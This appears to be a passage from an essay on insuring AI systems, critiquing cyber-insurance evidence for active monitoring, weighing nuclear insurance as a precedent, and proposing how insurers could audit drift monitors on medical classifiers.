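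Trout and colleagues cite cyber insurance as evidence that active monitoring works. Between 2018 and 2024, the best-performing quarter of American cyber insurers paid out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market average. But they define that quarter as the insurers with the lowest ratios, so it would look better than average even if the differences were entirely due to luck. The gap between the best and worst quarters widened during the ransomware surge of 2020, which could reflect better safeguards or more volatile losses. A fairer test would choose insurers by how they monitor customers and then compare their later results.

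Nuclear insurance is a more encouraging precedent. Trout and colleagues report that by the 1970s insurers rated the risk of nuclear accidents with remarkable accuracy, despite very little loss data. They credit this partly to on-site inspections by engineers. But reactors change slowly, so an inspection stays informative longer than a test of software that its developer updates every few weeks.

Monitoring can replace much of the loss history when errors are frequent and quickly confirmed. If a fraud detector handles thousands of payments a day, its error rate may be measurable within weeks. For rare, severe losses, past claims remain useful even when the technology is new. The cost of a late cancer diagnosis depends more on the patient's injury and the courts than on the software. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki could therefore take claim sizes from malpractice records and only the error rates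 from the classifier.

An insurer can measure what monitors miss without waiting for lawsuits. If it randomly chose 300 of the 915 classifiers whose monitors raised no alarm and paid for correct labels on enough of their recent cases, it would expect to find about 20 harmful shifts. It could then make a first estimate of the miss rate, and the affected hospitals could retrain their classifiers before more patients were harmed.
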